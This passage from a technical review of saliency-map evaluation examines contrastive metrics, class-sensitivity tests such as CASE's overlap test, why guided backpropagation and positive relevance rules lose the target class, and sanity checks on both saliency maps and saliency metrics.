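$$\text{PGS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[\tfrac{1}{|G_A|}\sum_{k \in G_A}\big(f_k(x) - f_k(x_\alpha)\big)\right]$$

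The Contrastive Group Score (CGS), for "why a car and not a truck?", combines the fall in one group with the rise in the other:

$$\text{CGS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{|G_A|}\sum_{k \in G_A}\big(f_k(x) - f_k(x_\alpha)\big) + \tfrac{1}{|G_B|}\sum_{j \in G_B}\big(f_j(x_\alpha) - f_j(x)\big)\right)\right]$$

Using differences instead of products makes each class's role easier to see, and dropping the brightness threshold means that a map's score no longer depends on competing maps. However, CCS does not subtract *A*'s initial lead. If the model gives *A* a probability of 0.90 and *B* 0.05, a map that ranks empty background first can keep the difference near 0.85 for many steps without identifying anything that favours *B*. A random or background-first control map would show how much this matters, but the results tables contain neither.

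### What the new metrics found

Elisha and colleagues tested two convolutional networks and two vision transformers on three image collections, with five methods for each network. To get a contrastive map from a method built for one class, they applied it to the difference $f_A - f_B$, and for a group they used the sum of its members' scores. Ordinary attention rollout has no class score to replace, so the "Rollout" in their tables is a version that uses gradients.

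Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) came first on all four metrics for every network and every collection. IIA extends integrated gradients by integrating through several layers of the network as well as the input. These are some of the scores for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | CCS (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | CAUC × 1,000 (lower is better) | CDROP × 100 (higher is better) |
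|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 11.41 | 3.16 | 7.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 14.73 | 3.29 | 8.15 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 14.59 | 3.22 | 8.40 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 20.29 | 3.46 | 5.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.48 | 18.45 | 3.35 | 7.54 |

Three of the four people who proposed the metrics, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, had also helped create IIA in 2023. That does not make the result wrong, and IIA's success does not depend on the new metrics, since it also leads on ordinary deletion, which other researchers devised, and on CAUC and CDS.

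CDROP is the exception. On the ResNet-50, it ranks IIA third, behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM, on all three image collections. Elisha and colleagues call this surprising, given IIA's overall superiority and focused maps, and take it as a sign that CDROP is unreliable. This reasoning is circular because it assumes IIA's superiority, which the metrics are supposed to establish. If we trust a metric only when it ranks the expected method first, that ranking can't count as evidence for the method. The pixel penalty and the threshold are better reasons to doubt CDROP, because they would apply whichever method came first.

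They also conclude that explaining groups is easier than explaining single classes, because PGS and CGS scores are higher than CCS and CGC scores. But the four formulas have different ranges, so their values are not comparable. The published scale is also unclear. A group has at least five classes, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so the mean fall in PGS cannot exceed 0.20 at any step. The reported PGS values reach 46.57, which is impossible if they are percentages averaged over the steps. This does not affect the ranking of methods within one metric.

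CCS and ordinary deletion rank the five methods almost identically, and only methods with adjacent ranks swap places. One explanation is that a method that answers one question well also answers the other well. Another is that both metrics blacken pixels and track probabilities, so they share any bias that black pixels introduce. Elisha and colleagues say that they saw similar trends when they used blurring, noise or inpainting instead of blackening pixels. That is reassuring, but it conflicts with Picard and colleagues' finding that rankings changed greatly when they varied the replacement value for deletion.

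The framework's main claim is that a contrastive question needs a contrastive metric. Testing this would mean scoring both kinds of map on both kinds of metric, much as Wang and Wang did with the logit and the probability. Elisha and colleagues instead scored each version of the map only on the metric it was designed for, so their results cannot show whether CCS can distinguish a pointwise map from a contrastive one. In the two-region example, CCS gives both maps the same score. With *u* as the predicted class, it tests a map for *v* over *u*, which ranks *L* above *R* because *R* counts against *v*. A pointwise map for *v* also ranks *L* first.

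## How can one test whether a map depends on the class?

A class-sensitivity test changes only the target class and compares the resulting maps, so it doesn't require altering the image or choosing a replacement value for removed pixels. A method that returns the same map for every class cannot explain why the model predicted one class rather than another, however well it scores on the deletion metric. But a method can pass the test and still produce unfaithful maps for every class.

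### Two classes, two maps

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, compared the classes that a network rated most and least likely for an image. Their score is the Pearson correlation between the two maps:

$$\text{CS} = \text{corr}\big(\mathcal{E}(x, c_{\max}),\ \mathcal{E}(x, c_{\min})\big)$$

A score of 1 means the two maps have the same pattern. Attention rollout would score 1 on every image. Li and colleagues expect a good method to score near zero or below, and they note that a low score is necessary but not sufficient.

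The scores are averages over two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC, and two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. VGG16 is an older convolutional network that ends in three fully connected layers. The table also gives insertion scores from the same study. Contrastive excitation backpropagation passes positive contributions back through the network and subtracts the map of an artificial opposite class.

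| Method | Correlation between the two maps (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.990 | 0.384 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.516 | 0.286 |
| Gradient | 0.461 | 0.282 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.226 | 0.397 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 0.430 |
| Occlusion | −0.099 | 0.308 |
| RISE | −0.239 | 0.434 |

Guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the class. For one photograph, the maps for "cat", the most likely class, and "bed", the least likely, were almost identical. Yet the method scored better than the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion on the insertion metric, which tracks only the predicted class.

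The negative scores of RISE and occlusion come from maps that highlight complementary regions, probably because hiding the cat lowers the score for "cat" and can raise the scores of other classes. So a low correlation does not show that a method found evidence for "bed", which the photograph may not contain. Nobody knows what a map for such an unlikely class should look like, and pure noise would also give a correlation near zero.

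In some tests, "sensitivity" refers to a different property. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) measures how much a map changes when the prediction changes, either because the image was altered or because the model was replaced with a version from earlier in training. Attention rollout could do well on this measure, since its map changes with the image and the model's weights, but not with the target class.

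### Why guided backpropagation ignores the class

The gradient method sends a signal for the chosen class back through the network, layer by layer, and blocks it at units that were switched off. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal. If $A^l$ stands for the activations at layer *l*, $R^l$ for the signal there, and each bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, the rule is:

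$$R^{l} = [A^{l} > 0]\,[R^{l+1} > 0]\,R^{l+1}$$

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that in an untrained three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class is chosen. The plain gradient of the same network looks like random noise.

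For a trained VGG-16, they write the map for class *c* as a weighted average of pictures $G_m(x)$, one for each neuron *m* in the first fully connected layer:

$$M_c = \sum_m w_{m,c}\, G_m(x), \qquad w_{m,c} \ge 0, \quad \sum_m w_{m,c} = 1$$

The class affects only the weights, so if the pictures are nearly the same, their weighted average is nearly the same for every class. Negative weights could cancel what the pictures share and leave their differences, but guided backpropagation removes negative weights.

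Nie and colleagues' argument that the pictures are alike is loose, because it relies on two neurons whose incoming weights have similar histograms, which does not show that similar weights are in the same positions. Their experiment is better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation, whether the network was trained or random.

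They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby". The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided map hardly changed. This is weaker evidence, because gradient maps change with small disturbances anyway. In Li and colleagues' stability test, the gradient was the least stable of the seven methods.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that image recovery explains only guided backpropagation. It offers a theory that also covers other methods with altered backward rules, including layer-wise relevance propagation.

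### How positive rules lose the class

One widely used version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions as it passes the class score back through the network. Each layer then acts as a matrix $Z_l$ of non-negative shares. If $v_c$ is the starting vector for class *c*, the map is:

$$M_c = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v_c$$

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, show that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $q\gamma^\top$. Multiplying it by any vector gives:

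$$q\gamma^\top v_c = (\gamma^\top v_c)\, q$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the class can change only the overall strength of the map, not its pattern *q*.

For example, suppose a network has two units per layer, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. All the relevance for "cat" starts on the first unit, and all the relevance for "dog" starts on the second.

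| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the pattern is almost the same for the cat and the dog, and its values still add up to 1 for both classes. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) calls a map conservative when its values add up to the class score. A map can therefore be conservative even when the location of its relevance has no connection with the class.

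Sixt and colleagues measured how much maps depend on the class in real networks, which have a limited number of layers. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Methods whose backward rules converge as layers are added scored very close to 1, while other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On VGG-16, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical on a picture of both animals.

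DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified backward rule that passed their tests. It compares the input with a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other during the backward pass. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. This result supports their explanation better than the theorem alone does, because they changed the supposed cause and saw the expected effect.

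Gu, Yang and Tresp noticed the problem earlier, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. According to Sixt and colleagues, that paper attributed it to the backward pass leaving out the masks of switched-off units and the record of which inputs each pooling step had selected. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation and argue that the contrastive remedy, which subtracts the map for everything except the chosen class, leaves the convergence in place. The resulting map looks much like the faint difference between Sixt and colleagues' cat and dog maps. Subtraction can therefore produce a map that changes with the class even when the underlying rule has lost most of the information about the class.

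Researchers could easily miss the fault. Sixt and colleagues point out that pictures in popular datasets such as ImageNet show only one class of object, so a map that always highlights the object looks right. People may also blame the network for a strange map. ROAR did not expose the fault either, since guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly on it.

### Why Grad-CAM maps can coincide

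Grad-CAM does not use a modified backward rule, and Sixt and colleagues do not count it among the converging methods. Its maps can still look alike for a simpler reason. Before the ReLU, the difference between the maps for classes *c* and *d* is:

$$\sum_k (\alpha_k^c - \alpha_k^d)\, A^k$$

The feature maps $A^k$ are the same for both classes, and only the weights differ. If most of the active feature maps peak on the dog's head, then most positive combinations of them peak there too, whether the class is husky or shih-tzu.

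This helps reconcile Grad-CAM's good score with the poor results below and with Selvaraju and colleagues' finding that its maps separate a cat from a dog. Different feature maps may respond to the cat and the dog, so changing the weights moves the bright area. The least likely class probably gives negative weights to feature maps that respond to the main object, and the ReLU then blanks out that area. A close runner-up gives many of those feature maps positive weights. Daroya and colleagues also report that Grad-CAM maps vary too little on datasets with finely divided classes.

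### Testing the two likeliest classes

The hardest comparison is between the two likeliest classes. Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025), in *CASE*, a paper they have since revised, take the most salient 5% of pixels in each map and measure how many appear in both. If $T_u$ and $T_v$ are the two sets of pixels, each of size *k*, the overlap is:

$$F = \frac{|T_u \cap T_v|}{k}$$

They combine the overlaps from many images with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test:

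$$H_0: \text{median}(F) \ge 0.50, \qquad H_1: \text{median}(F) < 0.50$$

The test subtracts 0.50 from each overlap, ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the negative differences with those of the positive ones. The method passes if the negative differences outweigh the positive ones enough to give a *p*-value below 0.05.

Williamson and colleagues applied this to four convolutional networks. They drew 1,000 validation images for each and kept those that the network labelled correctly. They tested Grad-CAM, four relatives that weight the feature maps differently, and their own method, CASE. These are the *p*-values on ImageNet, with two versions of the test for DenseNet:

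| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

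In the main comparison, which uses DenseNet's last convolutional layer, the test fails to reject the null hypothesis in 10 of 20 cases for the five older methods but rejects it in every case for CASE.

Failing to reject means only that the data give too little support for a median overlap below 50%; it does not prove that a method ignores the class. Nine of the ten failures have a *p*-value of 1, which in a one-sided test suggests that overlaps were mostly above one half. But maps that overlap by 60% are still far from identical, so these results do not support the paper's broader statement that many methods produce nearly identical explanations for different classes. A *p*-value also does not measure the size of a difference. With hundreds of images, a method with a median overlap of 48% could pass while one at 52% failed.

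The coarse grid behind the maps also affects the overlap. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 cells, so the top 5% of an enlarged Grad-CAM map covers the area of about two and a half cells. The overlap therefore depends mainly on whether the two maps peak in the same place.

### Noise passes the test

The main weakness of the overlap test is that random noise can pass it. A control method that ignores both the image and the model could draw new random noise for each class. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is 2,509 pixels. Each pixel in the top 5% for one class has a 5% chance of being in the top 5% for another, so the two sets share about 125 pixels, an overlap of 5%. This useless method would pass easily on every network. If it reused the same noise for every class, the overlap would be 100% and it would fail.

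Low overlap is therefore no evidence that a map found anything relevant to either class. A blank map can also give a misleading result, because all its pixels tie and the top 5% depends on how the software breaks ties. This might explain why ScoreCAM passes on ResNet with a *p*-value below 0.0001, even though Williamson and colleagues describe its maps as often "visually identical or absent" and show examples from a ResNet.

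### The layer can reverse the verdict

All five older methods pass on DenseNet when they use its last convolution. When Williamson and colleagues instead used the final normalisation layer, just before the classifier, only ScoreCAM passed. Had the main comparison used that layer, the older methods would have failed in 14 of 20 cases instead of 10.

DenseNet's good results are unlikely to be an accident of training. All methods passed each time the network was trained from five different random starting points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. However, this test cannot separate the effect of the network's design from the effect of the layer.

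Their explanation is that the last convolution is sparse and selective. On average, fewer than 20 of its channels (feature maps) were active for a class, compared with several hundred in the layers they used for the other networks. At the final normalisation layer, typically around 1,050 channels were active.

These counts should be compared with the size of each layer. In the standard DenseNet-201, the last convolution has only 32 output channels and the final normalisation layer has 1,920. Twenty active channels out of 32 is not sparse, and 1,050 out of 1,920 is just over half, so the share of active channels may be similar in both layers. The last convolution also supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier. A map based on it leaves out most of the evidence available to the network at that stage, so its better class-sensitivity result does not make it the better layer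 for explaining the prediction.

Whether a saliency map is class-sensitive depends on at least the method, the network and the layer. On DenseNet, for example, Grad-CAM is class-sensitive at some layers but not at others.

### How CASE removes shared evidence

CASE builds a map in four steps:

1. It computes the gradient $\gamma_u$ of the target class's score with respect to the feature maps *A*.
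2. It uses a table of the network's errors on validation images to find the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. The main experiments use three.
3. It averages the gradients of those classes to get $\bar\gamma$, and removes the part of $\gamma_u$ that points in the same direction:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

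4. It multiplies what remains by the feature maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Removing the shared direction is exactly what lowers the overlap between two similar classes. The effect is easiest to see when each of two classes is the other's only contrast class. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the angle between the remaining gradients satisfies:

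$$\cos(\gamma_u^{\perp}, \gamma_v^{\perp}) = -\cos(\gamma_u, \gamma_v)$$

The more alike the original gradients are, the more strongly the remaining gradients point in opposite directions. Suppose one feature map responds to a dog's fur and another to its pale eyes, and their gradients are (3, 1) for husky and (3, 0) for shih-tzu. The fur supports both breeds equally, and the eyes support only husky. If both feature maps are equally active, the ordinary saliency maps for both breeds highlight the fur most.

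For husky, CASE leaves (0, 1), so the map marks only the eyes, which is a good contrastive answer. For shih-tzu, it leaves (0.3, −0.9), and after the negative value is set to zero, the map marks only the fur. The two maps overlapped completely before and now don't overlap at all, so CASE gets a perfect overlap score, but its shih-tzu map is misleading. The fur adds 3 to both scores, so it doesn't favour shih-tzu over husky, and a correct contrastive map for shih-tzu would be blank.

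The overlap test is therefore circular when used to compare CASE with ordinary methods, because CASE removes what the test penalises, regardless of what the network relied on. In the experiments, what CASE removes only partly matches what the test penalises, because CASE takes its three contrast classes from the network's usual errors, which may not include the runner-up for a particular image. Williamson and colleagues also tried 1, 5 and 10 contrast classes, which made little difference to the overlap. Passing the test on all four networks confirms that the removal works as intended, but gives little evidence about whether the remaining areas affected the prediction.

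### A separate test of the same maps

Williamson and colleagues therefore also ran a removal test, which does not reward low overlap directly. They removed the most salient pixels for the predicted class and measured the fall in its probability. In the table, higher is better, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from CASE:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
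| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102* |
| LayerCAM | 0.169* | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154* |
| AblationCAM | 0.170* | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147* |

CASE is statistically indistinguishable from the older method in 15 of the 20 comparisons, better in three and worse in two. These counts follow the paper's table, which contradicts its text on one result. The text lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but the table shows the reverse, with a fall of 0.102 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.132 for CASE.

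On ResNet, four of the five older methods failed the overlap test, yet their confidence drops of 0.134 to 0.141 are very close to CASE's. One might have expected a clearer gain from CASE, since the probability depends on the gaps between classes and CASE is meant to find what separates them. The drops vary so much between images that the comparison could miss small differences, and the table has no random control to show how much any 5% of the pixels would matter. But these results give no general reason to think CASE maps are more faithful.

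Williamson and colleagues reply that a region can distinguish two classes even if removing another region lowers confidence more. They are right, so a modest drop in confidence does not refute CASE, but the confidence drop also cannot confirm that CASE found the distinguishing regions.

### When two classes share their evidence

Maps for two classes can overlap heavily and still be faithful. In the two-region example from the previous section, correct pointwise maps for both classes mark the same region because it supplies most of both scores. The two most likely classes are often similar, and Williamson and colleagues' examples include a green lizard against an American chameleon and a valley against a cliff. A network may well recognise both kinds of lizard mainly by the same scaly body, and a method that reported this accurately would fail the test.

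The example used to illustrate CASE raises the same problem. CASE is meant to tell a tiger shark from a great white shark by removing the marine features common to both. But if the network used the water to rule out land animals, a faithful explanation of why it predicted "tiger shark" should include the water. Leaving the water out could also hide a confounder, for example if the network recognises sharks mostly by the sea around them.

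The CASE paper answers this objection by presenting the method for work in which someone must tell competing predictions apart, such as auditing errors or understanding a misclassification. It describes the method's class-specificity as a complement to other strengths. This defence is reasonable, because someone who wants to know why a network chose "tiger shark" over "great white shark" has little use for two maps that highlight the same water.

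However, it narrows what the test can show about the older methods. Grad-CAM normally gives a pointwise explanation, so a high overlap may mean only that it was designed for a different question. A fairer comparison would use contrastive versions of the older methods. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare CASE with other contrastive methods, such as contrastive relevance propagation, and that this limits any claim that CASE is better in general.

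The overlap score could not rank those methods well either. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's maps for "husky over shih-tzu" and "shih-tzu over husky" are exact negatives of each other, so after the ReLU no location can be bright in both. Any contrastive method of this kind has an overlap of zero, apart from ties in blank areas, even if its gradients come from an unsuitable layer.

Williamson and colleagues state a more promising requirement at the start of their paper, that maps for unrelated classes, such as airplane and barbell, should differ more than maps for related ones, such as terrier and poodle. One could test this by measuring the overlap between maps for many pairs of classes on the same image and checking whether it falls as the classes become less alike. Fresh random noise would fail because its overlap is about 5% for every pair, and a class-agnostic map would fail because its overlap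 is always 100%. It would be difficult to decide how alike two classes are, since a dictionary may put two breeds close together when the network distinguishes them by completely different features.

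## What do sanity checks on maps and on metrics rule out?

Unlike class-sensitivity tests, which keep the network and change the target class, the best-known sanity checks for saliency maps keep the image and damage the network. They test only minimum requirements, so failing one is more informative than passing it. Researchers have since checked the metrics too, by measuring how consistent their scores are and by giving them maps known to be useless.

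### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of them, weight randomisation, compares a trained network's map of an image with the map from a copy of the network with random weights. In the cascading version, the tester scrambles the layers cumulatively from the output down to the input, computing a new map at each stage. Another version scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

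Label randomisation trains a second network on shuffled labels, which have no connection with the images. A large network can memorise these labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of its training images, although it could only guess on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a medical scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

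"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the tests on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are the product of a guided backpropagation map and a Grad-CAM map. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests.

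The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on the measure of similarity. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of the network were random, and the rank correlation of the absolute values reflected this. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the picture stays visible in the map even when the other factor is noise.

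Grad-CAM's pass is also less clear than the summary suggests. In Adebayo and colleagues' own plot, its maps changed as little as those of guided backpropagation, measured by the structural similarity index. They set no threshold for passing, so the verdicts rest partly on how the maps look. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that SmoothGrad passes although its maps turn into a noisy edge drawing.

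### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image, without a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues included one because its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Edges often fall on the object, so a viewer who expects the network to have used the object may take them for an explanation. Nobody would mistake noise for a good explanation, so the edge detector is a better control for judging maps by eye. Guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that failed the tests, produced the maps that looked most like the edge detector's.

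Adebayo and colleagues also show how edges can get into a map without any learning. They take a network with a single 3 by 3 filter *w* that slides over the image, followed by a ReLU and a sum. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) is:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} a_{i+p,\,j+q}\, w_{pq}$$

Here *a* is 1 where a unit is on and 0 where it is off. In an evenly coloured area, nearby units are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some units are on and others are off, so the gradient differs and the edge appears in the map, even if the filter is random. This map is a correct gradient of the random network, so a faithful method can produce edges for an untrained network. That complicates the claim that its map ought to change after training.

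### Does the task decide the result?

A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that a network with random weights may respond to the digit just as a trained one does, in which case the saliency maps for both networks should highlight it. The same may be true of ImageNet photographs that show a single centred object. Similar maps in these cases do not show that the saliency method ignores the network's weights.

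They treat the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the tester uses. Their remedy is to average the change in the map over several tasks *t*, each weighted by how probable it is given the image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(\mathcal{E}(x; f_t) - \mathcal{E}(x; f_{\text{random}})\big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

In one experiment, the two equally likely tasks were naming a digit and detecting whether its bottom half had been erased. All the images in the naming task were intact, but only half of those in the erasure task were, so for an intact digit the weights are 2/3 for naming and 1/3 for erasure. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for the random network and the naming network, but a clearly different one for the erasure network, so the weighted average is not zero.

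In another experiment, Yona and Greenfeld built images that each paired a photograph from one group of five classes with a photograph from a second group. The label depended only on the first group, so an espresso beside a baboon was labeled "espresso". After they trained a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy on this task, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso. With a random network, both methods highlighted both photographs.

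This one counterexample refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights, but it does not show that the method responds to the target class. No image contained two of the classes the network had learned, so the maps may show whatever the trained network responds to, regardless of the target class. That would fit the earlier finding that the maps for a cat and a dog are nearly identical.

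The revised test is also very easy to pass, because a change on a single task usually makes the average nonzero. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that it may be too weak to separate existing methods. The original problem also remains for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, where guided backpropagation gives much the same picture whether or not the network has learned anything.

### When a faithful map should stay the same

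*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods under weight randomisation. But they did much better when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured the fall in the class's probability.

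The conflict alone does not show which test is at fault. Removal tests have their own biases, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, and guided backpropagation had already scored higher than the gradient on insertion, although its maps barely changed with the class. Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek also helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the answer. But their main arguments can be checked without relying on the removal test.

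If a sanity check randomises only the top of the network, *g*, and leaves the lower part, $\phi$, intact, the output is $g(\phi(x))$. When $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of *g* can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map gives that pixel a value near zero both before and after randomisation. In one example on a VGG-16, the smooth surface of a lake stayed irrelevant after every layer above the twelfth was randomised.

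Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Take two groups of units in the last intact layer, $X_L$ with large activations and $X_S$ with activations at least *K* times smaller, and give each unit an independent random weight from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution to the next unit is positive, the probability that the small group's total exceeds it is at most:

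$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

With groups of equal size and *K* = 10, this is about 3%. It rises to 25% if there are a hundred times as many weak units as strong ones, so the argument is weaker when weak units greatly outnumber strong ones.

Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes correlated clearly with their original values. Because the output had changed little, a faithful map should have changed little too. A test that gives higher scores for larger changes would therefore give that map a low score.

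### How noise wins

Binder and colleagues' other main argument concerns the measure of similarity. For patches from two maps *A* and *B*, with means *m* and variances *v*, the structural similarity index is, apart from small constants that prevent division by zero:

$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{2\,m_A m_B}{m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{v_A + v_B}$$

Low similarity between the maps from before and after scrambling the network counts as good, but noise alone can lower it. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, which makes the similarity index very small. Suppose a method always draws the same pattern, with a variance of 1, whatever the network's weights, and adds fresh noise with a variance of *n* to each map. The similarity is then $1/(1+n)$, which is 1 without noise and 0.1 when *n* = 9. Adding noise improves the score from the worst possible to very good, although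 the maps become less informative and still do not depend on the weights. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may come from this effect.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether scrambling has any effect on a map but cannot rank the methods that pass. This seems right. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) also treats the test as pass or fail, and therefore leaves it out of its benchmark.

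Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the score in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") reduces the effect of noise by repeated sampling. In the example above, averaging 50 maps would cut the noise variance from 9 to 0.18 and raise the similarity to 0.85, which exposes the fixed pattern. Their Efficient MPRT scrambles the whole network and records how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no similarity measure. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), an earlier workshop paper on the same two tests, reports that both are more reliable than the original MPRT.

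Measuring the rise in complexity should give low scores to two of the controls, the edge detector and pure noise. The edge detector's map stays the same when the network is scrambled, and pure noise is already about as complex as a map can be. But the test assumes that a good map of a trained network is simpler than a good map of a random one. In Binder and colleagues' examples, much of the structure survived scrambling, which suggests that the difference in complexity may be small even for a faithful method.

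### What a pass leaves open

Reversing the pixel ranking of a gradient map, so that the most important pixel becomes the least important, makes it about as wrong as a map can be. The reversed map still passes the weight randomisation test exactly as well as the original, because reversing both of the maps being compared leaves their rank correlation unchanged. Attention rollout should also pass, although it produces the same map for every class. A method that generates new random noise each time passes without using the network.

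Some researchers still read a pass as evidence of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a transformer that produces its own saliency maps, then applies the cascading test to those maps, starting with the deepest layers. The maps changed a lot, and the paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but turning all the maps upside down would have produced the same correlations. The test is also used for other tasks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), for example, applies it to networks that locate objects as well as name them.

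### Do the metrics agree with themselves?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed the checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* from psychometrics, the study of mental tests. In their analogy, the network is the person being assessed, each saliency method is a test, each image is a rater who gives the network all the tests, and a metric scores the results. Psychometricians call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Tomsett and colleagues had no correct maps to compare against, so they could not check validity and checked reliability instead.

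They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, and used two metrics to score four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images. One metric removed pixels cumulatively, starting from either the most or the least relevant. The other removed single pixels and correlated each pixel's saliency with the resulting fall in probability. They replaced the removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

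To measure whether different images produce the same ranking of methods, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than chance would produce. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The removal scores below are for 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image:

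| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without it | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The best alpha, 0.48, means that the rankings of the methods differed between images about half as much as they would by chance. The edge detector raised this value because its low rank varied less between images than the ranks of the real methods did. Without the edge detector, alpha fell to 0.37.

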